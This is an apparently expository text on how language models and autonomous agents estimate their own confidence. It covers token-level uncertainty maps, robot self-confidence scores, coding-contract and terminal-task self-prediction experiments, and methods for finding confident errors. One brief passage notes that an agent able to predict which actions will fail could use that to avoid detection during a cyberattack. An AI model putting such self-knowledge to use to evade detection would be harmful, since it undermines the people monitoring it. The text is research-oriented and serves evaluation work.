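A long answer can be reliable except for one step. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measures four kinds of uncertainty at each token a language model generates: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

The method starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, it finds the directions in the model's hidden state that correspond to the doubtful words and to the certain words, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. It then scores the hidden state at each token by how far it points in each of the four resulting directions. The method needs only a single answer, which doesn't have to be graded, but it requires access to the model's weights.

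In one example, the researchers asked Qwen3.5 whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The tokens about what Shakespeare never specified scored highest on missing information, while those about Hamlet's love for Ophelia and his cruelty to her scored highest on conflicting evidence. The map shows each kind of uncertainty as a share of the total. These shares always add up to 100%, so a token can score highest on missing information even when there is hardly any uncertainty.

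Braun and colleagues also combined these directions with entropy into one uncertainty score per response. Across three models and four sets of 1,000 questions, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.711. The length of the model's reasoning did almost as well, at 0.686, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.524 for length but only to 0.693 for the combined score.

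A confidence signal that depends on answer length, such as the product of token probabilities, can make groups with long answers look weak. Comparing groups among answers of similar length is a simple check for this.

The AUROC figures don't test the token-by-token map, because the combined score uses readings of the four directions taken only at the end of the reasoning. The evidence for the map consists of examples. In a separate experiment, pushing the hidden state along these directions made the models less certain even on simple questions, so the directions affect what the models write. A direct test of the map would be to mark each step of many wrong answers and check whether the scores rise where the reasoning goes wrong.

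## Confidence in robots and other agents that act

Roboticists began to treat a machine's confidence in its own abilities as a separate subject about a decade ago. In 2015 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on competency-aware machine learning. Both dealt with machines that estimate how well they will do a job before a person relies on them to do it.

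Estimating the chance of success is harder for a machine that acts than for one that answers questions, because each action changes the situation for the next one. If a task takes 100 actions that must all succeed, and each has a 99% chance, the whole task succeeds $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the time. With a 99.5% chance per action, it would succeed 61% of the time. An agent that estimates 99.5% per action when the true chance is 99% would therefore overestimate its chance of completing the task by 24 percentage points.

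Real tasks rarely follow this formula. An agent can often undo a mistake, while one misunderstanding at the start can ruin everything that follows. It is usually better to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds, either by simulating it many times or by asking the agent how likely it is to finish.

### Five scores for a planning robot

A robot may have low confidence because the task is hard, its plan is bad or its map is wrong, and each problem has a different remedy. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, *Factorized Machine Self-confidence* (FaMSeC), therefore gives an agent five separate scores.

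The framework mainly suits agents that plan with a *Markov decision process*. This is a model of the task that lists the possible situations and actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. A program called a *solver* uses the model to compute a *policy*, which specifies an action for each situation.

The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts through a network of roads while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors help the truck estimate where the gang is. A supervisor, who doesn't know the details of the software, decides whether to send the truck or cancel the delivery.

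| Score | What it measures | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the agent's goals match the user's wishes | Unclear instructions from the supervisor |
| Model and data validity | Whether the agent's model matches the real world | A coarser model of time and space |
| Solver quality | Whether the plan is good enough, given the model | Fewer samples during planning |
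| Expected outcome | Whether the plan leads to acceptable results | An extra stop far from the destination, or a tighter deadline |
| Past experience | How well the agent has done on similar tasks | Failures on the same roads, or no earlier attempts |

The scores can affect one another. A more detailed model of the roads matches reality better, but planning with it takes more computation. If the truck's computer has no extra time, the plan and its expected outcome may get worse.

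Israelsen and colleagues give methods for calculating two of the scores, expected outcome and solver quality. They describe the other three as harder problems that still need work.

### Simulating the outcome

To calculate the expected-outcome score, the agent follows its policy in many simulated runs and records the total reward $z$ from each. The evaluator sets the lowest acceptable total, $z^*$. The *upper partial moment* (UPM) measures how far the runs exceed this standard on average, and the *lower partial moment* (LPM) measures how far they fall short:

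$$\text{UPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(z_i - z^*, 0) \qquad \text{LPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(z^* - z_i, 0)$$

In its simplest form, the score is

$$I_O = \frac{\text{UPM} - \text{LPM}}{\text{UPM} + \text{LPM}}$$

It is 1 if every run beats the standard and −1 if every run misses it.

The truck gains 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step on the road. If $z^*$ is 0, the truck has to arrive within about ten steps without meeting the gang.

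Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck 1,000 times in each of three road networks, always using the best possible policy. In one network, the gang always caught the truck. Another had only a few routes to the destination, so success depended on where the gang went. The third had several routes and ways to escape, and its score was much higher. The table illustrates the calculation with invented success rates, assuming that a successful run earns 700 points in total and a capture loses 1,200.

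| Road network | Successful runs | UPM | LPM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe route | 0% | 0 | 1,200 | −1 |
| Few routes | 40% | 280 | 720 | −0.44 |
| Several routes and escapes | 90% | 630 | 120 | 0.68 |

This is a small capability profile whose regions are road networks. The software is the same in all three, so the differences come entirely from the roads.

The agent already calculates an average reward when it plans, but that number is hard to interpret. Doubling all the rewards would double the average without changing what the truck does. The average also doesn't show the spread between good and bad runs.

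The expected-outcome score can be the same for gambles with very different risks. A 90% chance of gaining 100 points with a 10% chance of losing 900 gives a score of 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 100. A supervisor might accept one of these gambles and refuse the other.

The score is also not a probability. With the rewards in the table, it is positive only if the truck succeeds more than 63% of the time. For a capability profile, it is simpler to count the runs that meet the standard and ignore the margin. If a share $p$ of runs meet it, the score becomes $2p - 1$, so the network with few routes scores −0.2. An evaluator can convert this to a 40% success rate and compare it with the results of real deliveries. Israelsen and colleagues cite experiments that used this version to check the long-term forecasts of agents that learn their own model of the world.

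Real deliveries matter because the simulated ones depend on the agent's model. If the gang rides faster than it does in the model, the truck's confidence will be too high no matter how many runs it simulates. Extra runs remove only the noise, just as collecting more confidences doesn't remove a region's own error.

### Judging the plan

A low expected-outcome score could mean that the roads are dangerous or that the solver found a bad route. Comparing the truck's policy with the best possible one would show which, but computing the best policy usually takes too long. Israelsen and colleagues therefore allow comparison with any trusted reference solver.

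Two solvers may represent the task so differently that nobody can compare their policies action by action. Instead, the method compares the total rewards that each policy earns in simulation. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of total reward, the *Hellinger distance* $H$ between them satisfies

$$H^2 = 1 - \int \sqrt{P(r)\,Q(r)}\,dr$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the reference policy averages 600 points and the truck's policy averages 400, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 100. The distance is then 0.63. It would also be 0.63 if the truck's policy averaged 800, so calculating the score also requires knowing which policy is better.

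Treating the rewards as normally distributed is convenient but sometimes a poor fit. The truck's runs tend to form two clusters, deliveries and captures, with few results in between.

Running a slow reference solver before each delivery would also lose the time saved by using a fast one. Israelsen and colleagues instead train a second model to predict how a solver will perform on a new task. That prediction can be wrong too, particularly for a road network unlike those in the second model's training data.

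Other robotics researchers monitor the assumptions behind a robot's design, for example that the truck fits on every road and that its sensors work in hot weather. This can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out. However, a complex robot relies on more assumptions than anyone can list, and a false assumption doesn't always cause failure. For example, the truck might still get through with a faulty sensor if the gang's motorcycles break down.

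### Seven measures of a game-playing agent

Many agents learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The DARPA-funded paper *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presented a toolkit that examines such an agent after training. The toolkit runs the agent many times and calculates up to seven measures at each moment, all on a scale from about −1 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures |
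|---|---|
| Value | How much future reward the agent expects |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent prefers some actions to others |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the expected reward is rising or falling |
| Incongruity | How far the latest reward differs from what the agent expected |
| Riskiness | How much the choice of action matters |
| Stochasticity | How much chance affects the result of an action |
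| Familiarity | How well several learned models agree about what will happen next |

Stochasticity and familiarity roughly correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. These two measures require particular kinds of learning algorithm, so not all seven can be computed for every agent. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) had earlier applied five of the seven to a single agent in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

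When an agent chooses among separate actions, its confidence is

$$C = 1 - 2J$$

$J$ is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities divided by the maximum possible entropy, so the confidence $C$ is 1 if the agent always picks the same action and −1 if it picks all of them equally often. With four actions, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a confidence of 0.76, and an even split between two of the actions gives 0.

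That 0 may not indicate a weakness, because the two actions could be equally good, as when a robot can pass a table on either side. Action confidence measures how much the agent prefers one action, but a capability profile requires the probability that the agent will succeed.

Sequeira and Gervasio's results show how different these can be. They ran three agents 1,000 times each. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performed very well and consistently, but its mean confidence was −0.8. An agent that fought battles in the video game StarCraft II had a mean confidence of about 0, although it achieved its main objective in only 36% of its runs. Ranking the two agents by action confidence would put the less successful one first. (Hopper's actions are continuous forces, which require a different confidence formula, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable anyway.)

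Hopper's confidence also changed during each hop. For the foot joint, it peaked at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. Low confidence in mid-air probably means the choice didn't matter. An evaluator could distinguish this from real indecision by comparing the rewards that follow the actions the agent chooses most often.

Hopper's average value was also higher. It was above 0.5, while the StarCraft agent and a third agent, which played the brick-breaking game Breakout, had negative averages. This is consistent with Hopper's better performance but doesn't prove it, because the toolkit rescales each agent's value between the lowest and highest recorded for that agent. An average above 0.5 shows that Hopper's value was usually near the top of its own range. Hopper also had a familiarity score close to 1, which suggests that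 it rarely met anything new.

Grouping an agent's runs by their average measures can reveal weak areas within one game. Sequeira and Gervasio sorted Breakout runs into five groups without using the scores. The groups still separated many good runs from bad ones. One contained 451 short runs with a mean score of 12, and another contained 226 long runs with a mean score of 318.

However, the groups differed mainly in value and stochasticity, and much less in action confidence. Low value also needs careful interpretation, because the group with the lowest value came from late in the game, when the agent was losing its last lives but also had few bricks left to earn points from.

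### Tracing unusual moments to parts of the scene

An evaluator can use a sudden change in one of these measures to decide where to look. For the StarCraft agent, Sequeira and Gervasio described each moment with 529 features, such as the health of each army and its distance from the enemy. They trained a separate model to predict each measure from these features. Most were accurate, but the models for goal conduciveness and incongruity weren't, so the researchers didn't use them.

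The researchers then applied *SHAP* to moments when a measure was far outside its usual range. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. If a model predicts a confidence of 0.2 when the average is 0.8, SHAP might attribute −0.4 to one feature and −0.2 to another.

In one battle, the agent's confidence in how to use its attack aircraft suddenly dropped. The aircraft normally attack the enemy's headquarters, which has no defence against them. This time they turned back while the agent's ground troops were fighting enemy infantry, and the features with the largest SHAP values reflected the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio found similar scenes behind other drops in this measure. They suggest retraining the agent so that its ground troops avoid such fights when it has aircraft.

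SHAP explains the predictions of the second model, which may rely on features that merely correlate with the real cause. Replaying the battle without the enemy infantry would be a better test. If confidence stayed low, the infantry probably wasn't the cause.

### How self-assessments affect an operator's decisions

A robot's self-assessment helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions about which jobs to delegate. Suppose a robot succeeds at 75% of jobs in one area and 35% in another, jobs come equally from both, and each success earns $100 while each failure costs $100. An operator who always sends the robot earns an average of $10 per job. An operator who sends it only to jobs in the stronger area earns an average of $25 per job offered, counting the declined jobs as $0.

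Suppose the robot is overconfident by 20 points in both areas, so it reports 95% and 55%. An operator who sends it whenever its confidence is above 50% will send it to both areas and be back to $10. The robot still ranks the areas correctly, but its level error removes all the benefit.

There is some evidence that self-assessments help people understand an agent. In an earlier experiment, Sequeira and Gervasio used their measures to pick out moments in the behavior of agents with different strengths and weaknesses, then showed people short videos of those moments. Some measures conveyed an agent's abilities better than others, and seeing several kinds of moment helped people understand what the agent could do.

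Understanding an agent better doesn't guarantee better delegation. An operator might recognise a weakness and still send the robot because the alternative is too slow. Israelsen and colleagues cite evidence that their framework has clear benefits, but their own tests are numerical, and they leave experiments with human users to other papers. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same jobs, show only one group the robot's self-assessment, and compare the results of the jobs each group delegates. A third group should see only the robot's past success rate, because that number is easier to produce and might help just as much.

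### Predicting success at coding tasks

Language models now also work as agents that write code and use software. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025.

The simplest experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench test. Each model saw a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate.

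Every model was overconfident on average, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were worse at it than several of the Llama and GPT models, so their improvement started from a low level.

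### Deciding which contracts to accept

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The prompt included the earlier contracts and their results, along with a statement that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

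The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The researchers used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, which makes $2^9 = 512$ sequences. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, and the average profit per contract was

$$0.5 \times (\text{share of solvable contracts accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable contracts accepted})$$

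A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, even if its confidence separates solvable contracts from unsolvable ones well. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per contract. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which was the ideal share. Its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures.

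The improvement came mostly from accepting fewer contracts. The models that learned from experience corrected part of the error in their overall level of confidence, but discrimination, the ability to recognise which tasks were hard, improved only slightly in most models and got worse in several of the smaller ones.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions mostly matched their stated confidence. Each model tended to accept a contract when its estimate was above a certain threshold and decline it otherwise. With equal gains and losses, a model that aims only to maximize average profit should use a threshold of 50%. All the models were more cautious, with thresholds above 50%. A model with a 70% threshold, for example, treats a $1 loss as about 2.3 times as important as a $1 gain, because 0.7 × 1 ≈ 0.3 × 2.33.

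This caution explains how a small fall in confidence could lead to a large fall in accepted contracts. It also suggests that the stated percentages reflect something the models use to make decisions, which matters to anyone building a profile from those percentages.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge, because the original models all succeeded and failed on the same tasks. A model could have done well just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, as in Moran and Whiting's results.

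Better self-knowledge could also make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where a failed action may lead to detection. An agent that could predict which actions would fail could avoid them.

### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in existing software. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 of them with ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after submitting its work.

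For most models, these estimates didn't improve as the agent learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse.

In the Sonnet models, discrimination improved early on and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Suppose a Sonnet model starts at 60% confidence on two tasks. After ten calls, it might be at 85% on the one it will solve and 65% on the one it will fail, a useful difference. After fifty calls, its confidence might be 92% and 90%.

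Most of the OpenAI models improved steadily instead. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), estimates made after submission discriminated significantly better than those made after the first call. Several Sonnet models also recovered some of their discrimination when they reviewed their finished work.

These changes can distort a capability profile. If confidence rises with every call and an evaluator uses the final estimates, task types that take longer will look like strengths. It is safer to take the estimate at the same point in each task, preferably before the agent starts. An evaluator who wants to stop failing runs early should first use a labelled sample to find the point at which that model's confidence best separates successful runs from failing ones.

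### Small and large models on terminal tasks

A more recent experiment, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), compares estimates with success rates from many attempts. It tested two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and the much larger GLM-5.2. The tasks involved working in a command-line terminal, for example to repair software or process data. They came from two benchmarks, TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89.

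Each model saw only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times. The researchers compared the average of these estimates with the model's success rate over up to 32 separate attempts. In the table, the mean prediction is the success rate plus the overconfidence they reported.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Mean prediction | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
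| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

The predictions were far too high, but they fell on the harder benchmark by nearly as much as the success rates did. For Qwen3.5-9B, success fell by 20 points and the mean prediction by 17. This gives a $b$ of about 0.85 in the earlier ordering formula, and the other two models had similar values. Using these predictions to find the weaker benchmark would have worked for all three models, even though the mean predictions were up to 41 points too high. However, this compares only two benchmarks, and one of them was clearly harder for every model.

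The same predictions would have ranked the small models incorrectly. Qwen3.5-9B gave higher estimates than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks but solved fewer tasks.

Two tasks show how uneven the accuracy of the estimates can be. On one, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Both estimates were fairly close to the results. On the other task, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

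Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise success afterwards. Each model read the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, scored them from 0 to 1, and chose the one with the highest score. On TBLite, a random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect choice 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful on the task it had solved only once. Seeing the finished work helped, but a small model's judgement of success was weak evidence that an attempt had worked.

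An agent's success also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 43% of the time with one harness and 25% with another. The best harness for GLM-5.2 was the worst for Tmax-9B. The prompt asking for an estimate didn't mention the harness, so the estimate couldn't take these differences into account. A profile of an agent is therefore valid only for the model and harness that produced the results, and changing the harness means checking a new labelled sample.

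## Confident errors and underestimated abilities

In the terminal tests, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts. A *confident error* like this can make a weak area look strong. Low confidence on tasks that a system usually completes can have the opposite effect.

### Where the errors are in 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its confidence is at least 90% in 850 of them.

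| Confidence | Answers | Share wrong | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 850 | 6% | 51 | 799 |
| Below 90% | 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 11% | 111 | 889 |

Confidence is a useful signal here, because a low-confidence answer is nearly seven times as likely to be wrong as a confident one. But checking only the 150 low-confidence answers finds just 60 of the 111 errors. The other 51 are among the confident answers, which have a low error rate but are far more numerous.

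If those 51 errors are spread evenly over the subjects, they hardly change the order of a capability profile. They distort it much more if they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 100 of the confident answers are about tax rules that changed last year, and 36 of these are wrong, while the other 750 confident answers contain only 15 errors. The model's accuracy on the new rules is then 64%, but the profile shows this subject as a strength because the model's confidence in each answer is at least 90%.

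The low-confidence answers can mislead in the opposite direction, since 90 of the 150 are right. If 50 of the 150 are long multiplications and 48 of those are right, the profile shows multiplication as a weakness although the model's accuracy on them is 96%.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains confident errors with the example of a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence, because the dog's colour clearly fits the rule it has learned for cats.

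Language models can make the same kind of mistake with an ordinary word. A contract may define "day" as a working day, and a model that doesn't have the definition may confidently calculate the wrong deadline. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 456 artificial questions to test whether confidence reveals such errors. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence and two measures of agreement across ten repeated answers all had an AUROC of about 0.62. On common words with a new meaning, the agreement measures fell to 0.56 and stated confidence fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. In a related test that measured confidence from option probabilities, it flagged errors well once the prompt included the definition. So confidence was least useful as a warning when the definition was missing, which is when a user would most need the warning.

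### The same mistake every time

A model that has learned a false fact or a bad rule of thumb may repeat the same wrong answer with high agreement.

This happened often in an audit that Ding (2026) describes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course tested models from the GPT-4.1 family, sampling 50 answers to each question. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The last row comes from a separate comparison in which the model was prompted to reason step by step.

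| Model | Mean agreement | Most common answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's but no more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the matching answer was wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Some of these cases may be faults in the test, because a few questions looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

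Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. Shuffling is therefore an easy way to check multiple-choice confidence. If the model keeps choosing the second option after its content has changed, its agreement is weak evidence of what it knows about the subject.

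GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, but Ding's smaller test of newer Claude models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. This test had only 48 questions and ten answers per question.

### Training that rewards assertive answers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor calibration after this training to its objective, which is not a *proper scoring rule*. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability.

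The Brier score is a proper scoring rule in which lower scores are better. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.24 when it reports 60% and 0.40 when it reports 100%. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the model averages 0.6 points whatever confidence it reports, so nothing discourages it from reporting 100%. Reporting 100% becomes the better strategy if raters also give an extra tenth of a point to answers that sound certain.

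Calibration error rose in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B after instruction training, which fits this explanation. Ding suggests that such training may also concentrate a model's probability on one answer, which would raise agreement without raising accuracy, but the audit didn't test for causes.

### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues' study in the 2026 proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, also tested whether more reasoning improves calibration. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and had each model state its confidence as a number.

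On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5% from low to high effort. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only a little, and calibration error rose by much more.

The researchers then looked at questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Since every answer is wrong, calibration error on these questions equals the models' mean confidence. From low to high effort, confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

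Mei and colleagues think that long reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. That seems plausible for obscure facts, because a model that lacks a date can't derive it by reasoning, but it can write several paragraphs that make a guess look better supported. (The Claude Sonnet agents that became more overconfident as they worked on software tasks may have had a similar problem.)

An increase of 2 to 7 points is small compared with the gaps of 20 points or more that a coarse profile can detect, and the test covered only two models. But an increase of that size could still distort a comparison between subjects. If extra reasoning makes a model more accurate in science but only more confident in factual recall, the real gap between the two subjects grows, while the profile may show little change.

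Mei and colleagues also tried reviewing the finished reasoning. In a new session, a model is given the question, the reasoning and the answer, looks for flaws, and gives a new confidence without changing the answer. In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. The review found that the model had guessed the date from the artists' biographies, and lowered the confidence to 20%.

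The review worked better when the prompt explicitly asked for flaws. It improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Checking confident answers at random

The most dependable way to find confident errors is to mark some confident answers. This takes four steps.

1. Choose a threshold, such as 90% confidence.
2. Draw a random sample of the answers above it, with the same number from each subject.
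3. Mark them against an outside source, such as the current tax rules.
4. Compare the error rates of the subjects.

In the example, a sample of 50 answers from all 850 would contain about three errors, with about a 4% chance of containing none. This is enough to show that confident errors exist. But only about six of the 50 answers would be about the new tax rules, and perhaps two of those would be wrong, which is too few to identify the weak area. A sample of 20 answers on the new rules would contain about seven errors, compared with fewer than one in a sample of 20 from the other answers.

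Finding no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly $3/n$. So 50 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 6%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

Random checks are slow when confident errors are rare. Researchers also call these errors *unknown unknowns*, and several have looked for faster ways to find them. In 2015 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged people to find a model's unknown unknowns. The researchers observed that the errors tended to follow patterns rather than occur at random.

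Lakkaraju and colleagues used this observation to design a search that chooses which cases a person should mark. It needs only the model's labels and confidences, along with some recorded properties of each case.

1. Collect the cases that the model put in one important category with high confidence. The experiments used a threshold of 65%.
2. Divide them into groups with similar properties and similar confidence, each with a short description.
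3. Mark one random case from each group.
4. Give every group a score, and mark a random case from the group with the highest score.
5. Update the scores and repeat step 4 until the marking budget runs out.

The score for group $i$ is

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of checks in group $i$ that found an error, minus a small penalty for marking. The group has $n_i$ checks, and all groups together have $N$. The second term favours groups with few checks, which might contain errors that nobody has found yet.

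Suppose 30 checks have covered two groups, finding 2 errors in 4 checks of the first and 3 errors in 26 checks of the second. Ignoring the cost of marking, their scores are 1.80 and 0.63, so the next check goes to the first group. The full method also gives older results less weight, because marking removes cases from a group. A result from when a group had 40 cases left counts half as much when 20 are left.

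The main test used 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. The researchers trained a classifier on half of them, after removing every black cat and every dog that wasn't black. They then searched for errors among the photos it confidently labelled as cats, checking at most 20% of them. The search checked many photos from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer of white cats, where the classifier was usually right. It outperformed both checking at random and starting with the photos in this set that the classifier was least confident about.

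The search has an advantage only if the errors cluster and the recorded properties can describe the clusters. In the tax example, a property such as "depends on a rule changed since last year" would lead to the errors quickly, while question length probably wouldn't. The test also used a bias the researchers planted, which is likely easier to find than a natural one.

*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) searched for naturally occurring unknown unknowns, or errors made with high confidence, in two models that predict whether students will succeed. It used data from six courses and concluded that these errors were a serious problem for such models.

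### Disagreement with a second model

Another way to find confident errors is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. If a model gives the same answer every time and several other models give different ones, at least one of the models is wrong.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. They sample a few answers from each model and use a program to rate how similar any two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. They then calculate

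$$\text{self-disagreement} = 1 - s_{\text{own}} \qquad \text{total} = 1 - s_{\text{others}} \qquad \text{extra} = \text{total} - \text{self-disagreement}$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among the model's own answers and $s_{\text{others}}$ is their average similarity to the other models' answers. Suppose a model gives the same answer each time, so its self-disagreement is 0. If its answer has an average similarity of 0.9 to the others, the total is only 0.1. If the similarity is 0.3, the total is 0.7, which is a warning that the model's own agreement doesn't give.

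The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten sets of tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had clearly higher extra disagreement than right ones. The method therefore helped detect errors that repeated sampling misses.

It also improved discrimination overall, using the same number of sampled answers. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

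The gains were smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarizing an article, because two good answers can differ a lot. Disagreement could therefore make open-ended writing look like a weak area, just as checking whether a model's own answers agreed made the headache-drug question look like one. Disagreement is most useful when each question has one right answer.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute. A second model processes the first model's answer once, without generating any text, and the score measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. This score predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty on MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K.

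Of the 850 confident answers in the example, a second model might disagree with 31 of the 51 wrong ones and 40 of the 799 right ones. These figures are invented. Someone who checked these 71 disputed answers and the 150 low-confidence ones would mark 221 answers and find 91 of the 111 errors, compared with 60 from checking only the low-confidence answers.

### When both models share the error

In that example, the two models agree on the remaining 20 errors. Language models learn from similar text, so they may learn the same false facts. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models can then disagree too little.

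Ding measured how often this happens by comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The last column shows how often two models would choose the same wrong option by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
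| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

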